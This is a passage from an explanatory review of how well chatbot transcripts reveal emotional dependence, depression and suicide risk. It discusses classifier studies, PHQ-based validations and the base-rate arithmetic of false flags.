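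Relatives sometimes notice emotional dependence on a chatbot because they can see changes in a person's offline life, whereas the company has only the person's messages. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide alleges that he had become deeply attached to one of its personas and withdrawn from his offline activities.

Withdrawal symptoms are especially hard to find in chat transcripts because they occur when the person can't use the chatbot. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep. Their transcripts would have ended just before those symptoms were clearest.

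### OpenAI's classifiers

Phang and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to detect emotional attachment from text. They wrote prompts for 25 LLM classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, and ran them over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers checked each conversation as a whole for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 were narrower and ran only if a relevant broad classifier gave a positive result. Twelve of these covered the user's messages, six covered the chatbot's messages and two covered an exchange between them.

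The narrower prompts describe things that people say. The prompt for eagerness about future interactions includes the example "Can't wait to talk to you again tomorrow", and the one for treating the chatbot as human includes "You always know how to make me feel better". The affectionate woman would therefore trigger at least two classifiers every evening. The terse man would trigger few or none, partly because the prompt allows the LLM to answer "no" when a message is too short to judge.

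People with no attachment to the chatbot could easily trigger other classifiers. The one for distress when the chatbot is unavailable counts frustration during delays or when the chatbot is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". That would include an accountant who swears because the chatbot's spreadsheet formula doesn't work.

To protect privacy, the team had no one read the 3 million conversations, so nobody could check the classifiers' labels against the text. The team tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples but didn't report its sensitivity or precision. They describe the results as statistics about patterns of use, not as accurate descriptions of individual conversations.

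The team compared "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had been among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of voice mode users. Power users triggered the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often. Of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in over half of their conversations.

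### People who call ChatGPT a friend

For about 400 users, the researchers had both classifier results and answers to an 11-question survey written by OpenAI. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers in a larger share of their conversations, including the classifiers for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot.

This is good evidence that the classifiers detect something real about how people relate to ChatGPT. But it partly tests whether people describe the chatbot consistently, because one classifier's examples include "You're a great friend" and another counts references to the chatbot as a friend. The affectionate woman would say she considers ChatGPT a friend, but that alone doesn't show that she depends on it.

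The comparison gives average rates for groups, which can differ even when individuals' rates overlap heavily. If a classifier triggered in an average of 20% of conversations for people who call ChatGPT a friend and 10% for other people, many of the others could still be above 20%. Phang and colleagues did not report how often a classifier's result would correctly identify a particular user's group. The 400 were also heavy users who chose to answer a pop-up survey.

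Heavy use was more apparent in the chat text than in what people said about themselves. In the full survey of 4,076 people, power users were only slightly more likely than other respondents to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and only a minority of each group held either view.

### The 28-day trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a separate experiment by the same teams, this time using proper dependence scales, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine conditions. These combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics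 or whatever the participant liked).

The conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes, according to the revised version of the paper. People who chose to use the chatbot more than required did worse, regardless of condition. An early summary by Phang and colleagues reported some differences between voice and text after adjusting for time spent, so older accounts of the trial may differ.

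The researchers also ran the EmoClassifiers on the trial participants' 31,857 conversations and compared the results with the participants' questionnaire answers from the start of the study, which they could not do for the 3 million conversations. Lonelier participants triggered the classifiers more often, and those with more social contact triggered them less often. There was no similar pattern for emotional dependence, measured by ADS-9, or problematic use, measured by PCUS.

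That is the most direct evidence on whether text reveals dependence, and it is discouraging. The classifiers seem to have detected loneliness, which is a reason people seek comfort from a chatbot, but not which users had come to depend on it.

This result is limited evidence for three reasons. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after one week, when many participants may have had little to report. A third of the participants were told to discuss personal matters, which triggered the classifiers regardless of how those people felt about the chatbot. People who signed up for a paid study may include few who are seriously dependent, which would leave little difference for the classifiers to detect.

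### Why long conversations trigger more flags

In the trial, a conversation counted as positive for a classifier if any single message triggered it, so long conversations had more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is then about 10% in a conversation of 10 messages and 63% in one of 100. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours would look more attached even if nothing they wrote was unusual.

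Phang and colleagues describe a correction. They choose a standard length of K messages and ask how likely it is that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation with N messages, m of them flagged, the score is:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set to 10, a 100-message conversation with one flag scores 0.10 instead of 1, and a 100-message conversation with ten flags scores 0.67. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their original score of 0 or 1.

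When the researchers applied the correction, the heaviest users scored lower than before, but heavier users still triggered the classifiers more, so length alone doesn't explain the link between time spent and emotional content. The paper's main results are uncorrected.

The correction can underweight a real disclosure. If the one flagged message among 100 is "I've stopped seeing anyone but you", it may be the most important line in the log, but the formula counts it as a tenth of a flag, just as it would if the flag were a mistake.

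Summarising a person by the share of their conversations that are flagged introduces another distortion, because that share depends on how they divide their chats. Someone who opens a new chat for every question may have a rate of 2%, while someone who keeps everything in one thread can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. The LLM judged each of the 3 million conversations as a whole rather than message by message, which avoids the arithmetic above but not this distortion.

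### Flags for what the chatbot wrote

Some of the classifiers describe the chatbot rather than the user. They record whether it used a pet name such as "sweetie", claimed to be sentient or made demands on the user. These are useful for studying a product, but a flag for a pet name shows only that the chatbot used one. The user may have asked for it, ignored it or disliked it.

In the trial, the researchers instructed the engaging voice to express feelings openly. It triggered the classifiers for the chatbot's messages more often than the neutral voice did, but the classifiers for users' messages showed no such difference. A score that added both kinds of flag together would therefore partly measure the chatbot's instructions.

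OpenAI's published test for emotional reliance also scores the chatbot's replies, not how well the company can recognise a dependent user. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of test replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment rose from 51% to 98% between two versions of the model. No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians agree that a particular chatbot user is dependent.

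### Time spent as a signal

A company could easily measure hours of use without reading any transcripts, which would at least identify heavy users who write tersely. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted emotional engagement with the model better than any other factor they examined. In the trial, the heaviest users had significant increases in emotional dependence and significant decreases in contact with other people.

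Time spent with the chatbot only weakly predicts the change in any one person's social contact. The correlation was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Those with less social contact at the start went on to use it slightly more, so some of the difference may have existed before they used the chatbot.

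*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot. Among the 183 participants, 21 days of use had no significant effect on social health or relationships. However, three weeks of assigned use is mild exposure compared with nine hours a day, and a few people could have been badly affected without a significant change in the average.

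What people use a chatbot for also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that more intense use of Character.AI was associated with higher well-being overall. Well-being was lower among people who used it mainly for companionship, and lower still if their use was intense. They measured intensity by questionnaire and did not measure dependence, but their results are a reason not to treat every heavy user as a person in trouble.

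Milton and colleagues found that session length, which they say is the focus of current legislation on companion chatbots, did not distinguish people who felt dependent from those who didn't. People who felt dependent used chatbots more often ("several times a day" rather than "several times a week"), and their use had grown more over time. All of this was self-reported, and most of these people felt dependent on chatbots for work and study.

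Even the hours spent in typed conversation are hard to measure. To cover both text and voice, Phang's team counted the gap between messages as time spent if the next message came within a minute, and counted 15 seconds if it didn't. Suppose the terse man writes every two minutes and the chatbot answers within five seconds. Each exchange then counts as 20 seconds, and his nine hours become an hour and a half. The researchers acknowledge that the rule tends to underestimate time spent. A company could choose a better rule, but no rule could establish whether he spent the gap reading or doing something else.

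Change over time might be more informative than a total, because it compares a person with their own past. Phang's team fitted a trend line to the daily classifier results of each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the rise.

### Newer evidence from companion apps

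*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of dependence in real logs. The researchers analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, an app built around a single companion. They defined 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot about one's own feelings, and separately defined 35 kinds of harm, so they could count affection without assuming that it hurts anyone.

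At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts, and the annotators found evidence of harm linked to the chatbot in 10.5%. The 63% is not the share of users who were dependent, because the two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy" was enough to count as the latter. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

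Five annotators, none of them clinicians, agreed fairly well (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 across the 14 behaviours). They agreed least about compulsive return, with an alpha of 0.53. The researchers then tested three open LLMs, which could identify 12 of the behaviours with an F1 of at least 0.70. The models missed the other two every time: compulsive return and saying that one has no need to talk to other people, which are the closest of the 14 to what OpenAI's definition requires.

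The failure is not strong evidence about the LLMs, because the annotators had found only one case of compulsive return and five of the other. The rarity of these cases is more informative. People almost never wrote that the chatbot had replaced someone, even in 114 logs from companion apps, where attachment should be easiest to find. The annotators identified displacement of a human relationship as a harm in only one of them.

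Many of the logs were also too short to show whether a person was returning compulsively. Among donors whose files had usable timestamps, half had chat histories spanning less than about two and a half hours. Nguyen and colleagues say that identifying compulsive use and displacement may require records of use over time and the person's own account. Chatbot companies already have some of these records. Messages at four in the morning, night after night, are some evidence of lost sleep, though a night-shift nurse might send them too.

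The test conditions were also easier than those in a live product. The LLMs saw up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live classifier would not have. One in five test messages was a true example, far more than in ordinary conversation. The researchers had also removed 41 transcripts of pure role-play by hand. Role-play would make detection much harder on Character.AI, where Zhang and colleagues found romantic role-play in 68% of the sessions their participants donated. The logs of 93% of donors included at least one companionship conversation, although only 12% of everyone surveyed had named companionship as their main reason for using the app.

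Questionnaires can collect information that these logs leave out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, which users reported when asked.

As of 2026, no study seems to have collected long chat logs and a dependence questionnaire from the same people and tested how well the logs predict each person's score. The donors in Nguyen's sample had answered survey questions about their attachment and the intensity of the relationship, but the paper checks its LLM labels against the annotators' reading of the text, not against those answers.

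## Transcripts tested against the person's own answers

Researchers have compared chat logs with the same people's answers to a standard depression questionnaire, a test that is missing for dependence. This comparison can catch errors that all readers of a transcript share. For example, if a depressed man uses ChatGPT only for help with spreadsheets, nobody could tell from his log that he is depressed, but his questionnaire answers could show it.

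Depression is the best test so far, although it is not one of the three conditions chatbot companies have focused on. It is common, so a study of ordinary users will include plenty of cases. People can also usually report its symptoms, such as poor sleep or a loss of interest in things, whereas someone with a delusion doesn't recognize it as one.

### The questionnaire

The two main studies used versions of the Patient Health Questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often the person has had each of nine depression symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Moderate symptoms start at 10, which is the usual cut-off. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, so its highest score is 24.

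A high score doesn't establish that someone is depressed, because the questionnaire measures symptoms but not their cause. The parent of a newborn could reach 10 on exhaustion, broken sleep, poor concentration and skipped meals alone. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis in which the cut-off of 10 had 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity against diagnostic interviews. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies that had given people both the questionnaire and a structured interview. It estimated that 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, but interviewers diagnosed major depression in only 12.1%.

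A stricter scoring rule lowers the number of cases but doesn't necessarily identify the right people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (2015), a survey of 4,483 German adults, used a rule that requires a particular pattern of symptoms rather than a total score. The questionnaire identified fewer cases than the interview (2.7% against 3.9%), and only about half of the people who counted as depressed on the questionnaire also counted as depressed in the interview. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 between the two methods.

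In the studies that Levis and colleagues pooled, a classifier that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would therefore still flag about twice as many people as the interviewers diagnosed. Interviewers are fallible too, as the low kappa for major depression in the DSM-5 trials shows. A company that wants to know who is struggling may not mind the difference, because the exhausted parent might need help with or without a diagnosis. The questionnaire's main advantage for testing transcripts is that the score comes from the person, independently of anything a reader sees in the log.

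### 766 ChatGPT histories

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They found them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants donated their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in total, and completed the PHQ-8. The typical participant had about 105 conversations over 13 months. On the PHQ-8, 195 participants (25%) scored 10 or more.

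On average, the higher scorers had a larger share of conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%) and of conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). They also used words such as "I" and "my" about a fifth more often. An LLM assigned the topics and nobody validated its labels, but clock times and pronoun counts require no judgement. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and gender.

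These differences were small compared with the variation between individuals. The gap in mental-health conversations was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen higher scorer would have a larger share of such conversations than a randomly chosen lower scorer about 60% of the time.

Predictions from the text were no better. The researchers used LIWC, a dictionary program, to count how often each person used words from categories such as pronouns, work and anxiety. They trained a logistic regression on these counts and tested it on people left out of the training data. The best version used only the person's own messages and had an AUC of 0.591, with 34.1% precision and 48.7% recall.

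The model flagged about 279 participants. About 95 of them had scored 10 or more, and the model missed the other 100 who had. Flagging 279 people at random would have caught about 71. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening or triage, and that their results would not justify silently screening people's private histories.

The weak result makes sense because, even among the higher scorers, about 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health. A random sample of conversations unrelated to health showed no reliable difference in how much personal information the two groups disclosed. Depressed people may commonly use chat for unrelated tasks, like the man with the spreadsheets.

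The predictions could also have been weakened because the PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while the chat histories covered a year or more. When the researchers repeated their group comparisons using only the last 14 days, the gaps in mental-health conversations and night-time use were about as large as in the full histories. They did not report predictions for individuals from recent text alone. Such predictions would have had little text to use, since 128 of the 766 people had no conversations in those two weeks and the others had a median of seven.

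### A week with Ash

Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, using conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. All seven authors work for and hold equity in Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has a commercial interest in the method. The company has not released the conversations or the training code, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

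The study covered 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in their first week. The researchers started with Qwen 3.5, an open LLM, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs an estimated PHQ-9 score. They trained it on the conversations of 3,111 users whose scores they knew. Few of these users had low scores, so the researchers added 2,413 users whose scores they estimated with Claude or earlier versions of their own model.

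They then tested the model on 422 users it had not seen. The table compares the results with those from the ChatGPT histories. The ChatGPT specificity is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | ChatGPT histories | Ash conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 766 | 3,953 (422 in the test) |
| Text | Whole history, typically 13 months | First week, up to 300 messages |
| Share scoring 10 or more | 25% | 82% |
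| Method | Word counts, logistic regression | Fine-tuned LLM |
| AUC | 0.591 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 49% | 92% |
| Specificity | 68% | 64% |
| Precision | 34% | 91% |

The Ash model's precision is less impressive than it looks because about 80% of the users in the test scored 10 or more, so flagging everyone would have given a precision of about 80%. About a third of the users the model placed below the cut-off had in fact scored 10 or more.

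The model's estimates correlated well with the real scores (r = 0.67), but they were off by four points on average. Guessing the average score for everyone would have given an average error of roughly five, judging by how widely the scores varied. Errors were worst at the extremes. Of the 29 users with minimal symptoms (a score of 0 to 4), the model placed only one in the right band, rating 18 as mild, nine as moderate and one as moderately severe. It rated only 51 of the 127 users with severe symptoms as severe. When the text is ambiguous, a model trained to keep its errors small will give estimates near the average, which was about 16 here.

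A five-point change on the PHQ-9 is generally considered clinically meaningful, and the model's typical error is close to that, so the model might miss a real deterioration or report one that had not happened. The researchers say they would need to test the model against changes within the same person before using it for alerts, and their study had only one score per user.

Neither study shows how well transcripts reveal suicidal thoughts that people report on a questionnaire. The PHQ-8 has no question about them, and the Ash model predicted only the total score, even though 60.6% of Ash users reported such thoughts at least some of the time.

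### When the transcript contradicts the form

Some of the Ash model's apparent errors may be errors in the questionnaire answers. Tieleman and colleagues had another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, compare 750 transcripts with the same users' questionnaire answers. For example, a user might tick "not at all" for sleep problems and then tell Ash about lying awake. The LLM judged that 10.1% of the transcripts contradicted the person's score. The rate was 33.3% among users with minimal symptoms, a quarter of whom had answered zero to every question. Some of them probably clicked through the form to get to the chatbot.

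A contradiction doesn't show whether the form or the transcript was misleading, though. The PHQ-9 covers the two weeks before a person first used Ash, and the conversation came afterwards. Someone who was fine until yesterday might download the app because of a breakup. The LLM might also have mistaken ordinary distress for depression, and the researchers don't report having a clinician check its judgments.

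Careless answers also can't explain why the model failed to recognise people who were well. If a third of the 29 users with minimal scores had given misleading answers, about 19 would still have had minimal symptoms, and the model classified at most one of them correctly.

The LLM could also answer that a transcript lacked the evidence to judge the score either way. The researchers did not report how often it did. That figure would have been a useful estimate of how often a week of conversation about someone's mental health is not enough to judge how depressed they are.

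### Why the Ash model did better

At least three differences between the studies could explain the gap in their results: the mix of users, the kind of text and the method.

The mix of users explains most of the difference in precision. With the ChatGPT study's share of cases, the Ash model's sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 47%. But AUC does not depend on how common cases are, so the mix can raise it only if the cases are more severe or the other people are healthier. The average scores of cases and other people were about 10 points apart in the ChatGPT study and, judging by the published severity bands, about 12 points apart in the Ash study. That difference of about 2 points is probably too small to affect AUC much.

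The content of the chats probably affects the results a lot. People open Ash to talk about how they feel, while most people open ChatGPT to get something done. The Ash users had also just answered nine questions about their symptoms, which may have influenced what they brought up.

The method could matter just as much. A program that counts words treats "I never feel sad" as evidence of sadness, while an LLM can take the whole sentence into account. The Ash model was also trained on data from several times as many people.

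Earlier research doesn't settle whether the kind of text or the model matters more. Tieleman and colleagues cite studies of psychotherapy transcripts in which the text correlated only modestly with symptom severity, at 0.45 or lower. Therapy patients also talk about how they feel, so this suggests that the right kind of text is not enough without a good model. Tieleman and colleagues also cite a study of Instagram posts whose AUC of 0.63 is close to the result for ChatGPT histories. That suggests instead that everyday text contains little evidence, but the study also predates current LLMs, so its method may have been the problem.

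An experiment could separate the two explanations by trying both methods on both kinds of text, training on the same number of people each time. Slingshot AI could easily do half of this by running the word counts on its own transcripts. The text would explain most of the gap if the word counts reached an AUC of 0.80 there, and the method would explain most of it if a fine-tuned model reached 0.80 on ChatGPT histories. Ideally, the same people would contribute both kinds of conversation from the week they filled in the form, since people who download a mental-health app may differ from people who take paid surveys.

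If the method explains the gap, a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot could expect to do much better than 0.591 with its own LLMs. If the text explains it, a better model would mainly help with users who already talk about their feelings, and would still miss the man with the spreadsheets.

The chatbot's messages may also have helped the Ash model, which was given both sides of the conversation. Tieleman and colleagues do not say whether Ash could see a user's questionnaire answers. If it could, its replies might have reflected the score, and the model could have learned to infer the score from them. The paper cites a similar problem in earlier research, where models that seemed to detect depression in interview transcripts had relied heavily on the interviewer's scripted questions. Testing the model on users' messages alone would show how much its accuracy depends on the chatbot's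 replies.

### Models that fail on new groups

The Ash model was trained on data from Ash users, and its makers have tested it only on other Ash users. They say it would need validation on other platforms and populations before anyone used it to screen the public. Research on social media suggests that its accuracy could fall substantially in those settings.

The best-known example concerns schizophrenia. Few researchers can access patients' accounts, so many had trained models on a substitute for a diagnosis, such as a tweet announcing one. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) recreated three of these substitutes on Twitter and trained a model on each to distinguish the people it identified from other users. They then tested the models on 20 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia and nine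 healthy volunteers. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on other patients and volunteers.

| People the model learned to recognise | AUC on similar people | AUC on the 29 patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who tweeted that they had schizophrenia | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| The same, if two psychiatrists judged the claim genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
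| Patients with a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to rate the healthy volunteers as more likely to be ill than the patients. The model with the best score on Twitter did worst on patients. It had learned to recognise people who take an interest in mental health, a group that includes carers and campaigners as well as patients. It treated words such as "stigma", "illness" and "thanks" as signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of health. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill. The model that used the psychiatrists' judgements missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

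The psychiatrists agreed closely about which tweets were genuine (kappa 0.81), but the model trained on their judgements did no better than chance on patients. The psychiatrists had read 21 tweets from each person but had never met the people they were judging. Clinicians who label chat logs are in a similar position, although they usually have more text.

The test was small, and part of the drop may come from the change of platform. The first three models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from the patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth model was trained on Facebook posts too. But a chatbot company that bought a detector developed on helpline chats or Reddit posts would be making a similar switch.

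A model can also work for the group it was trained on and fail for another. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 depression scores from 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and the same gender balance. A model trained on White participants' posts accounted for about 15% of the variation in other White participants' scores (a correlation of 0.39) but less than 2% of the variation in Black participants' scores (0.13).

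Training on more data from the group the model serves badly, which is the usual remedy, didn't help here. A model trained only on Black participants' posts also reached a correlation of just 0.13 on other Black participants, and it did somewhat better on White participants (0.20). Replacing word counts with BERT, an older neural language model, produced the same pattern.

One reason is that White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" and "me" more, a well-known sign of depression, but Black participants used these words at about the same rate whatever their score. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not appear in Black people's writing in the same way, or may appear in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice.

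It is unclear whether the same problem affects chat logs. People may write differently to a chatbot in private than to their friends on Facebook, and a current LLM might pick up signs that BERT missed. But Sehgal and colleagues also found that higher and lower scorers differed in their use of first-person pronouns in ChatGPT histories. Their sample included only 12 Black participants who scored 10 or more, too few to check whether the difference held for them. Tieleman and colleagues reported no results by race.

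## Rare conditions and false alarms

A classifier's flags would more often be false on a general-purpose chatbot than on a mental-health app, even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same on both. For each user who has the condition, the general-purpose chatbot has many more users who don't and who could be flagged by mistake.

### How the base rate changes precision

In a group of N people with base rate b, bN people have the condition and (1 − b)N do not. The classifier correctly flags sensitivity × bN people and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

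precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

By Bayes' rule, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 47% when 10% of people have the condition. When 0.15% of people have it, the precision falls to 1.2%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction at the end is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence a flag provides. For the depression model trained on Ash conversations, the figures from Tieleman and colleagues give a ratio of 0.92 / 0.36, or about 2.6. A flag raises the odds of depression from 4:1 to about 10:1 among Ash users, but only from about 1:3 to about 0.87:1 among people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Precision therefore falls from 91% to 47% even if the model works equally well on both groups.

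### OpenAI's estimates

Depression is common, but the conditions that chatbot companies most want to detect are not. OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

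The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. Some people are counted in more than one row. OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve, and it does not seem to have published newer figures.

The number of users has since grown to more than one billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

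These rates describe what people typed, and the share of users who are suicidal is probably higher. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. The survey doesn't contradict OpenAI's rates, because serious thoughts are more common than planning and many people would never mention either to a chatbot.

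### A million users

Suppose a company screens a million users in one week, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are planning suicide. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | False flags | Precision at a base rate of 0.15% | Precision at a base rate of 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% | 6% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% | 39% |
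| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% | 86% |

At 99% specificity, roughly seven out of eight flags for suicidal planning would be false. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote about a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, 100 would have it, and a test with 99.9% specificity would also flag about 1,000 healthy people.

Finding more of the true cases improves precision only slightly. If the classifier with 99% specificity caught all 1,500 instead of 1,350, its precision would rise from 12% to 13%. Halving its false alarms instead would raise precision to 21%. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 99.985% for nine out of ten.

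Some published classifiers fall far short of this. The precision and recall that Grimland and colleagues reported for detecting suicidal chats on the Sahar helpline imply a specificity of about 96%. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 2% of that classifier's flags would be correct. This comparison is too harsh, though, because the helpline's other users were also in distress and hard to distinguish from suicidal ones. Most ChatGPT users are asking about things like recipes or code, and a competent classifier would almost never flag them, so its specificity should be much higher in ordinary traffic.

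When few users are at risk, a classifier can have high specificity in ordinary traffic and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of users write about suicide without being at risk, such as novelists, nursing students and people whose friend has died. If a classifier wrongly flags one in ten of them and nobody else, its specificity is 99.9%, but only 57% of its flags are correct. For 93% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one in a hundred of them.

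People who write fiction or role-play about suicide send the messages that are hardest to interpret. In 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. The evaluation measured the quality of replies, not the accuracy of flags, but a model that responds poorly to a story about suicide may also misjudge whether it is only a story.

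Single messages are harder still to classify, because signs of psychosis or mania are even rarer at that level. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, only about 8% of flagged messages would contain such signs.

### Why measured rates can be too high

False flags also distort estimates of how common a condition is, because a company that counts flags counts the mistakes too:

measured rate = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

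If 0.07% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will flag 0.063% of users correctly and almost 0.1% by mistake. The measured rate is then about 0.16%, more than twice the true rate.

Anyone who knows the classifier's accuracy can solve the equation for b and correct the estimate. OpenAI hasn't said whether its rates are corrected or are simply the share of users its system flagged. Suppose the 0.15% for suicidal planning is the raw share and sensitivity is 90%. Then the true rate depends heavily on a specificity that OpenAI has not published:

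| Specificity | True rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.11% | one third |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | two thirds |
| 99.85% | 0 | all |

Measuring specificity this finely takes a very large test. Among 1,000 people without the condition, a classifier with 99.95% specificity would raise 0.5 false alarms on average, and one with 99.85% would raise 1.5. A test of that size could not reliably tell them apart, even though the first would find real cases and the second might raise only false alarms.

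The published rates also limit how often OpenAI's classifier could flag people by mistake. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged for psychosis or mania, false flags can't exceed that share, so the specificity must be at least 99.93%. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody was ill. The worst row in the table for a million users therefore probably doesn't describe the system behind OpenAI's estimates. It could still describe a live detector, since a company may set a looser cut-off to find people who need help than to estimate how many there are.

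### Screening the same people every week

If a chatbot company screens its users every week, false flags accumulate. With a weekly specificity of 99.9% and independent errors, a well user has about a 95% chance (0.999^52) of getting through a year without a false flag, so about 5% of well users would be falsely flagged at least once. Among a billion well people who used the chatbot all year, that is about 50 million. With a specificity of 99%, about 41% of well users would be falsely flagged.

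False alarms are not independent from week to week, because people keep writing about the same things. A novelist whose chapter about suicide triggers a flag in March will probably trigger another one in April. In the extreme case, the classifier would falsely flag only the same 0.1% of people every week, and the share of people falsely flagged over the year would still be 0.1%.

The classifier produces about 52,000 false flags a year per million users whether its errors are independent or repeat on the same people. Independent errors would give many people one false flag each, while repeated errors would give about a thousand people 52 each. Someone who gets the same unwanted helpline message every week while writing a novel might well stop using the chatbot for it. The real pattern is presumably somewhere in between, but no company seems to have published how often users who are well get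 flagged again. An update to the classifier could also move the errors to different people.

True cases also accumulate over a year, because crises begin and end. If 0.15% of users were planning suicide in any given week and each crisis lasted four weeks, about 2% of users would go through one within a year, assuming nobody had two. So comparing the 5% with the weekly 0.15% would exaggerate the problem. But false flags could still outnumber people in crisis by more than two to one over the year, even though most flags in any one week were correct.

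### From suicidal planning to suicide

These calculations all concern whether someone is in a particular state. Predicting a suicide is much harder because suicides are much rarer. Elbarbary and colleagues give the American suicide rate for 2022 as 14.2 per 100,000. If a million chatbot users died by suicide at that rate, fewer than three would die in a week. If a classifier identified the people about to die with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, about one in 400 of its flags would be correct.

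No classifier is likely to be that accurate. Researchers have tried to predict suicide for decades, often with far more information than a chat log contains. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, pooled 365 studies from 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time. In a shorter account for psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro wrote that guessing would be right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor did much better than 60%. Most of the studies tested one risk factor at a time over about ten years, so they could not show what many factors together might predict over a week.

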